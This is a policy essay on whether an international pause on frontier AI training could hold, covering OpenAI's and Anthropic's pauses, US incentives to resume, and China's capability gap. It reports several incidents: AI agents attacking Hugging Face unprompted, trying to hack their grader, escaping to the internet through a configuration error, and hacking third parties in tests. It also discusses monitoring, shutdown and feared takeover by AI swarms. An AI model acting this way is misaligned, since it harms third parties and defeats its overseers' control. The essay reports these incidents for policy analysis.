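# Can an international pause on frontier AI training hold? US incentives to resume and the threat of Chinese cyber sabotage

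## What would an international pause be, and what has been paused so far?

An international pause on frontier AI training would be an agreement between governments to stop training the most capable AI models, either for a fixed time or until the parties have met some condition. American and Chinese companies lead the field, so an agreement that left out either country would achieve little. No international pause exists. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no commitment to halt or slow training.

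The pauses so far have been smaller. Two American companies have stopped parts of their own work for days or weeks at a time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so in August 2026 and again in September. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has put off the start of training for its next model from November to January. Each company made its own decision to stop and decides for itself when to start again. These pauses are a poor substitute for a treaty, but they are real cases of developers stopping frontier work, and "pause" meant something different each time.

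### Which part of the work stops?

Developers make a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the model learns the patterns and structures of language from a vast amount of unlabelled data, according to a Reuters report in IOL, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). A run can take months, and researchers may not know how well the model performs until the end. Pretraining is also the most expensive stage and the one that gives the model its basic abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

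The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, Deutscher (2026) describes RL as a method for honing a model's reasoning skills. RL carries risks that pretraining mostly does not, because the model may run code and use software tools during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts RL runs with its frontier models among the company's highest-risk work, because these runs can combine advanced capabilities with access to sensitive systems and networks.

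Then the company starts using the model, often well before any customer does. Staff test it and use it for coding and research, including research towards the next model. (Running a trained model for any purpose is called inference.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. A pause that stopped all training but allowed internal use would therefore leave part of the loop in place, because existing models could still design experiments and write code for when training resumed.

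Release is the last stage, and companies often delay it for safety reasons. Anthropic kept its Mythos model off the market between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the company). The US government has intervened at this stage too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6. None of this was an order to stop training. A developer that delays a release gives up revenue, but its researchers can still use the model.

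Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, for instance by making developers wait a set period between models or prove that their safeguards work before they go further. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But the term is used loosely. OpenAI announced its August stoppage under a title about pacing, and Amodei later used the same word for a stop to pretraining. The label is therefore a less reliable guide than which work stopped, for how long, and who could restart it.

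For an international agreement, the most important feature of a pause is whom it binds. A company that pauses on its own binds no one else, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. A national pause would take a law or a government order and would bind every developer in the country, but a US pause would not bind Chinese developers. In an international pause, governments would promise each other to stop training frontier models. Each would then have to enforce the promise on its own companies and find a way to verify that the others had done the same.

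### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act through software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance.

OpenAI first responded by halting inference with frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the halted workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 7 August, the company determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. According to Deutscher, a model at that level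 can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed its response to both. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It gave no dates for this pause but described it in the past tense, and said its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Many workloads involving Astra were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

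OpenAI wrote in a September post that the pause "did not halt all research". Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. Some Astra training already met the new requirements and went ahead. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's August announcement did not mention pretraining, so there is no sign that this stage, the longest and most expensive, stopped.

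OpenAI's condition for restarting the large run was that it first assess its models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment" (alignment means making AI systems behave as their makers intend). According to *Path to Astra*, a post the company published in September 2026, it restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI had published no measurable threshold, so an outsider could not have told from the August announcement whether the evidence was sufficient by then.

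The stoppage left OpenAI with new monitoring that slows work a little for as long as the company keeps it in place. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. In this respect the August measures were a short pause followed by a mild, open-ended form of pacing. Experts whom Fortune consulted estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay to research was presumably a larger loss, but OpenAI has not put a figure on it.

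At the time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to DIGIT, a technology news site. OpenAI had to pause training again within weeks. On 26 September Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. A research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet.

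The September pause was broader than the August one but slightly shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and also stopped internal inference with its frontier models. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

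OpenAI set the terms of that restart itself. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutdown. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the company also barred internet access. Neither news report mentions OpenAI needing outside approval. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported that they had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

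OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. In a voluntary pause, that delay is discourteous at most, but if two governments had each promised to stop, three weeks of undisclosed training would be a violation.

### Anthropic postpones a beginning

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked third parties during tests. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic described a narrower pause in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, saying it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

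Anthropic's autumn decision to delay training was different because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. In an essay of 30 November, a sequel to his September one, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces the passage in full. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at that point. It wanted the time chiefly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run.

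Anthropic therefore stopped only the first stage of one future model. Smaller-scale internal research continued, and Amodei conceded in a note to the essay that it would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all, UA.News reports. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are in the process of moving. Anthropic also continued to release products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, although it held some newer models back from general release until it had better defences against misuse.

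Anthropic will begin pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress on security, and will wait past January if it is not satisfied by then. The company both sets the security standard and judges whether it has met it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Estimating how much of that lead such a delay would use up requires modelling. But the delay may not be what it appears to be. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using its computing power for their later stages, as part of its normal cycle. Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts.

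These doubts are fair and hard to settle from outside, but there is some evidence against them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and the prospectus it filed on 26 October already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the announcement was old news presented more flatteringly. But it also grants that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so believes that something really was delayed. The delay is probably real, but how much it harms Anthropic is unknown.

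### What the companies say they want

Pressure for a slowdown came partly from inside the industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify how to do this, as Center for American Progress notes, and that vagueness presumably made the letter easier to sign.

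In his September essay, Amodei argued that talk of a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. He changed his mind about slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration of AI development, which he attributes to AI's role in it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

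Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could verify what it was doing. Anthropic immediately committed to this. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would prevent this. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei did not want the slowdown to let China overtake, and he backed tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In response, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

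The November sequel turned to legislation. Amodei now asked for a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models and audit developers.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access.
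- A speed limit would prevent full RSI, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance.
- The law would also provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The wait restricts internal use, which a ban on training alone would not cover.

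In the same essay, Amodei described pausing or halting AI's advance as "infeasible and undesirable". His September essay gives at least part of the reasoning for "undesirable", which is that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, used his own numbers to argue against stopping alone. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only about 60% if another company does. Stopping unilaterally would then be a bad bet for Anthropic. The arithmetic is correct, but every developer can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and then nobody stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. The argument against stopping alone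 doesn't count against a pause that binds everyone at once. The relevant objection to that kind of pause is Amodei's other claim, that it is infeasible.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested locating the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in an X post that NDTV Profit's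 *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced.

Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes to stop development. According to the same article, the main difference between the two companies' November proposals is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement among laboratories, while Anthropic would leave it to the law.

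Still, Altman and Brockman acknowledged the weakness of pausing alone. They wrote that OpenAI had made its September decision "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. An agreement between governments would have to solve the same problem on a larger scale.

Governments have made little progress towards a pause. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected one because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". Just before the US-China talks planned for that month, the Center for American Progress hoped only for modest results, such as an emergency line for urgent safety concerns and a working group on pacing. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later in September had similar results. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as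 Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither obliges any company in either country to stop a training run.

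## Why would the United States resume training?

The reasons to resume training depend on who is deciding. A company's managers can end a voluntary pause whenever they like, as OpenAI's did in October, but the government decides when to end a pause it ordered. Investors can't order anyone to train a model, but they can make a pause expensive for the people who can. A long pause would harm each group differently, and only some of their reasons for ending it involve China.

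### Who can order a restart

Anthropic's managers are unusually well protected from ordinary shareholders, who could not vote to end a pause even if all of them wanted to. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

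On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have enough votes to keep or break that promise. The trust might object, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

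The federal government seems to have more formal power over finished models than over training. In June, its export controls on Anthropic's models cut off access for foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei was still asking for the government to have the power to halt development temporarily, which suggests that it has no clear power to do so now.

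To join an international pause, the United States would have to create a power to order developers to stop training, and whoever held that power could also lift the order. If the pause rested on the president's authority alone, it would last only as long as a president supported it. If Congress wrote it into law, a president who wanted to resume would have to persuade Congress first.

### What the companies would lose

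Each of the leading American companies has rivals close behind, so each has reason to fear a pause that the others don't join. With this in mind, Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic later offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

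The autumn delay to pretraining is some evidence against this account, since Anthropic delayed alone and without a comfortable lead. But the February change still matters. The old policy would, at least on paper, have required the company to stop in some circumstances, whereas the new one gives it a stated reason to continue if it is level with its rivals.

Falling behind would cost an AI company money quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the market lead for long. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only about 45% in the third, to $16.96 billion. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on a run of models that customers disliked while OpenAI's Astra impressed people,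 though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

The 80% revenue figure mainly shows how fast customers would leave a company that paused alone. Customers move to the newest model because it is better than the old one. If nobody released a better one, most of them would presumably keep paying for what they had, so a six-month pause across the industry would probably not cut revenue by 80%.

Customers would also have cheaper alternatives. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models (which anyone can download) trail closed ones by only about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer with no new model would have to compete on price, and prices have fallen by 97% since the end of 2024.

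Anthropic also has very large bills to pay. The Tech Portal reports that by early November it had signed or planned purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing and the infrastructure around it. Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due in the first 12 months. (Lower totals, such as Yeni Şafak's $417 billion, leave out contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.) Many of these contracts require the same payment however much computing Anthropic does. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic expects to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's bill from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity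 arrives, which Anthropic expects in December.

On average, Anthropic owes almost $6 billion a month over the coming year, or about $8 billion over a six-week pause. It would not waste all of that money, because it could still use its chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or study the models it already has, and demand for computing is strong enough that Amazon expects to run short of capacity this year and next. But Anthropic could not train frontier models, the use that justified buying so much computing.

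Anthropic could afford a pause for a while. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing then raised about $79 billion for the company, and a private sale of shares to technology companies raised another $26 billion. The total is more than three times what falls due in the next 12 months, before counting any revenue. A pause of several years would be harder to afford. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could strain the company's finances and raise the risk of default, because customers pay mostly for what they use while many infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic also has no other business to fall back on comparable to Google's and Meta's advertising.

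So financial pressure would not force Anthropic to restart within weeks, but competition might. The company's accounts also don't show how a pause would affect its strategy. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A pause that covered AI-led research as well as training would stop that plan.

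### What investors would lose

Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, or roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes little sense unless investors expect much larger revenue later, which probably requires better models.

Anthropic's managers also have a stake in its share price. Most pre-listing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell most of their shares, and the co-founders and largest shareholders must wait up to a year. A pause beginning in early 2027 would therefore start before many of them could sell. This might affect the managers' judgement even if they are sincere about safety. OpenAI faces less of this pressure for now because it plans to delay its listing until 2027.

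AI stocks fell in September after several chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But when Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on 30 November, the company's shares rose by more than 10% during the day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches points out. Still, there is no sign that investors saw six weeks as a serious loss. A longer halt across the industry would probably cause AI stocks to fall, as they did in September.

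The damage would also spread well beyond the developers' shareholders. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI stocks have produced nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, supply its computing and resell its models. If Anthropic stopped growing, they would lose money on their shares and perhaps on those contracts. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5% of US GDP next year, and argues that any commercially costly decision by the leading companies would probably affect the entire economy. An administration deciding whether to extend a pause would therefore consider share prices and growth as well as China.

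### The government's reasons

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. According to La Tercera's *Guerra fría silenciosa*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins in AI wins. He has also said that there will be only one winner, probably the United States or China. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies regard the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, and that Trump sees light regulation as the way to keep American dominance.

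David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The quotation comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that disputes his conclusion and favours slowing down if safety requires it. Sacks's argument is stronger than a general appeal to competition, because it implies that even a short pause would use up a noticeable part of the lead. It assumes that China would keep training while the United States waited, as Treasury secretary Bessent did when he said "the Chinese won't pause".

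The military argument for resuming training rests partly on how frontier models are already used. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, news outlets reported in June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If that is right, part of the US government already uses frontier models as weapons and would want better ones. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that O'Reilly, a conservative commentator, said Trump believes China would "weaponize" AI and dominate the world with it. This is O'Reilly's account, and Trump may not hold the view in that form.

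Cyber-defence is a more sympathetic reason to resume. Anthropic said in its prospectus that in September 2025 it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that the group had succeeded in a few cases. Chinese developers may match today's best American models within months. Until they do, American defenders can use those models to find and repair flaws before attackers with similar tools find them. If American training stops and Chinese training doesn't, defenders lose that head start. Amodei writes in his November essay that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

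Codebreaking is one reason the United States might resume training. In late November there was speculation that leading laboratories had made mathematical discoveries that could undermine some forms of encryption. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even so, US officials would understandably not want another country to make the next such discovery first.

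The White House prefers a voluntary accord to a slowdown. Trump and technology executives agreed to the accord on 29 September, and the White House announced the assessment after a meeting about it. Signatories will aim to hire external auditors by the end of December, and to set up minimum internal controls and convene an independent board committee by the end of January. These milestones concern how companies supervise their models, and the White House announced no limit on how fast companies may train new ones.

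The politics may be changing. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Garekar wrote in September that Congress was divided and that significant safety legislation looked unlikely before a major incident. Since then, the Democrats have won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which makes such legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. A president who ended a popular pause would lose political support, though the same voters might blame him for a fall in the stock market.

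### The case for going slower

Some of the strongest opposition comes from people who build the models. 1,300 employees signed the July letter, and in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then echoed the claim about extinction, according to Martin. If they are right about the danger, a six-month lead over China would not protect the United States, because an American system that escaped control would be as deadly as a Chinese one.

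The executives' case is about enforcement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. By November he was arguing that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. He also has a commercial motive, since a law would keep his company from losing customers to less careful competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Trump's allies could accuse most people in this debate of self-interest, including some on their own side.

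Sacks, for example, was saying that every month counted while pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad, according to 80,000 Hours, which adds that the New York Times found he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. (Sacks says that ethics officials approved his arrangements.) The inconsistency matters more than his motives. Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips and on copying the outputs of American models. A government that believed every month mattered could gain some months by restricting access to both, instead of relying only on faster training. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten export restrictions, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

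Neither the July letter nor Amodei asks for an indefinite stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats his concerns about authoritarian states and lost benefits, and adds that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Of his three reasons for not stopping indefinitely, only the concern about authoritarian states depends on what China does.

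### Which reasons survive if China stops too

If China has joined the pause, both governments have bound all their own developers, and each side can detect a large training run by the other, the United States has much less reason to fear being overtaken. Under these conditions, Bessent's objection is false. Sacks's argument also fails, because a month of waiting uses up the American lead only if China spends that month catching up.

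A pause could set a ceiling on capability and let everyone train up to it, or it could freeze all large training runs in both countries. Under a ceiling, Chinese developers could catch up while American ones stood still, without anyone cheating. A freeze would be more likely to preserve the American lead. American officials who worry about being overtaken should therefore care a great deal about which kind of pause is proposed.

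The companies would also have less to fear from one another. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". In a binding pause, all companies that complied would face similar constraints. Anthropic changed its policy in February to avoid stopping while others carried on, so that change gives it no obvious reason to resume in these conditions either. In his September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

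A coordinated pause would probably still leave AI companies with a commercial reason to resume training. It would protect each company's position relative to the others, but they would all still have computing bills to pay and no new models to sell. The financial harm would depend largely on whether the pause allowed inference. If it did, they could keep selling their existing models and use their training chips to serve more customers. Even then, lower-cost developers might catch up with the best permitted models and push prices down.

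Investors might also become more impatient over time. Share prices would presumably fall when governments announced a long pause, and anyone holding the shares after that would stand to gain from a restart. The companies could not lawfully restart on their own, so they would lobby federal officials, who would have their own worries about growth and the stock market.

If China pauses too, the cyber-defence argument for resuming training becomes much weaker, and may even favour the pause. Defenders could keep using existing models to repair software while Chinese attackers waited for better ones. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities as part of its recent security work, according to UA.News, so defenders have plenty to do without a more capable model. The United States would still want better offensive weapons and still face threats from countries and criminals outside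 the agreement.

Suspicion would remain too, because no system of checks is perfect. An official who believes that the winner in AI takes everything will worry about even a small chance that China is training in secret, and may find it easier to justify a secret American programme as insurance. Amodei warns in his own plan for global coordination that compliance would be difficult to verify. Better checks would reduce this motive, but the more officials think a successful cheat could gain, the better the checks would need to be.

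The benefits of AI would still be a genuine reason to resume. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, a long pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, whether or not China took part. Whether people think a pause justifies those deaths will depend on how high they think the risk of extinction is.

Finally, some officials want to win the race, not just avoid losing it. If Trump means what he says about there being only one winner, he would not consider a tie with China a success. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and a pause on training would remove the main use for much of that advantage. An administration that expected to win would therefore have a reason to resume training even if it were certain that China was complying with the pause.

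## How much of the American lead would a pause cost?

If American companies stopped training frontier models and Chinese companies carried on, the Chinese companies would eventually catch up. How long that took would depend on how far behind they are now and how fast they could advance without new American models to learn from. Researchers have measured the current gap fairly well, but the speed is much harder to estimate because the leading American companies have never all stopped at once.

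### How far behind is China?

The usual way to measure the American lead is to take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and count how many months earlier an American model first scored as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It found that between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

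The scores behind that average are uncertain. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, and Epoch's best estimate of its score is 144.6. American models reached about that level in March and April that year, which suggests a lag of seven or eight months. But Epoch's error range for V3.2 is about 141 to 147. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just under 142 in February 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 just over 147 in July, so the lag for this model could be anywhere from about five months to nine or more.

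Newer estimates are similar. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that China's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article added that the gap could grow to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and copy models.

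Release dates probably make the lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and an index based on releases doesn't count a model until it goes on sale. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued in a December 2026 essay that Chinese companies tend to rush to release their models, so it added two months to the American lead. The two months are its own estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check.

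Any of these numbers could also mislead a government planning a pause. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position). Epoch measures the backward-looking gap because that requires only past scores, but the government needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast. If American progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei believes, China may take longer than seven months to repeat the last seven months of it.

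### How Chinese developers keep up

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how far behind China would be without American help. According to ChinaTalk's description of the method, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP looked at how capabilities have risen with compute in the past and concluded that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

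Distillation means prompting one model to generate outputs that a developer can use to train another, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation appeals to Chinese companies because American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, and a Chinese company can train on the solutions American models find without running most of the failed attempts.

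IFP's figures are at least consistent with one another. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would reduce the American advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, a fourfold advantage gives 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch observes. The estimate could still be wrong, because errors in the 13 months and in the benefit of distillation could cancel out.

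The estimate of distillation's benefit is the less well supported of the two. IFP based it partly on experiments by DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk concedes that such evidence is scarce. In a DeepSeek experiment described by Hindustan Times, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But copying a company's own large model into a small one is much easier than matching a rival's best model. Other researchers have reached estimates near IFP's, though with a wide spread. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

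Chinese companies have other ways to benefit from following. They can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and they can pay much less for training data and reinforcement learning environments by buying them a few months later. ChinaTalk calls all of this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. It suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

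ChinaTalk claims that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would soon have nothing new to copy if American companies stopped producing better models. The United States would then have less to lose from a pause than people commonly assume when they picture China continuing at full speed. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down.

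### How long the lead would last

A simple formula shows how much depends on drafting. Suppose the United States stops all work that improves its frontier models, and China doesn't. Let L be the American lead in months and P the length of the pause in months. Let k be the share of its previous pace that China keeps, measured against the American pace before the pause. Then:

remaining lead = L − kP

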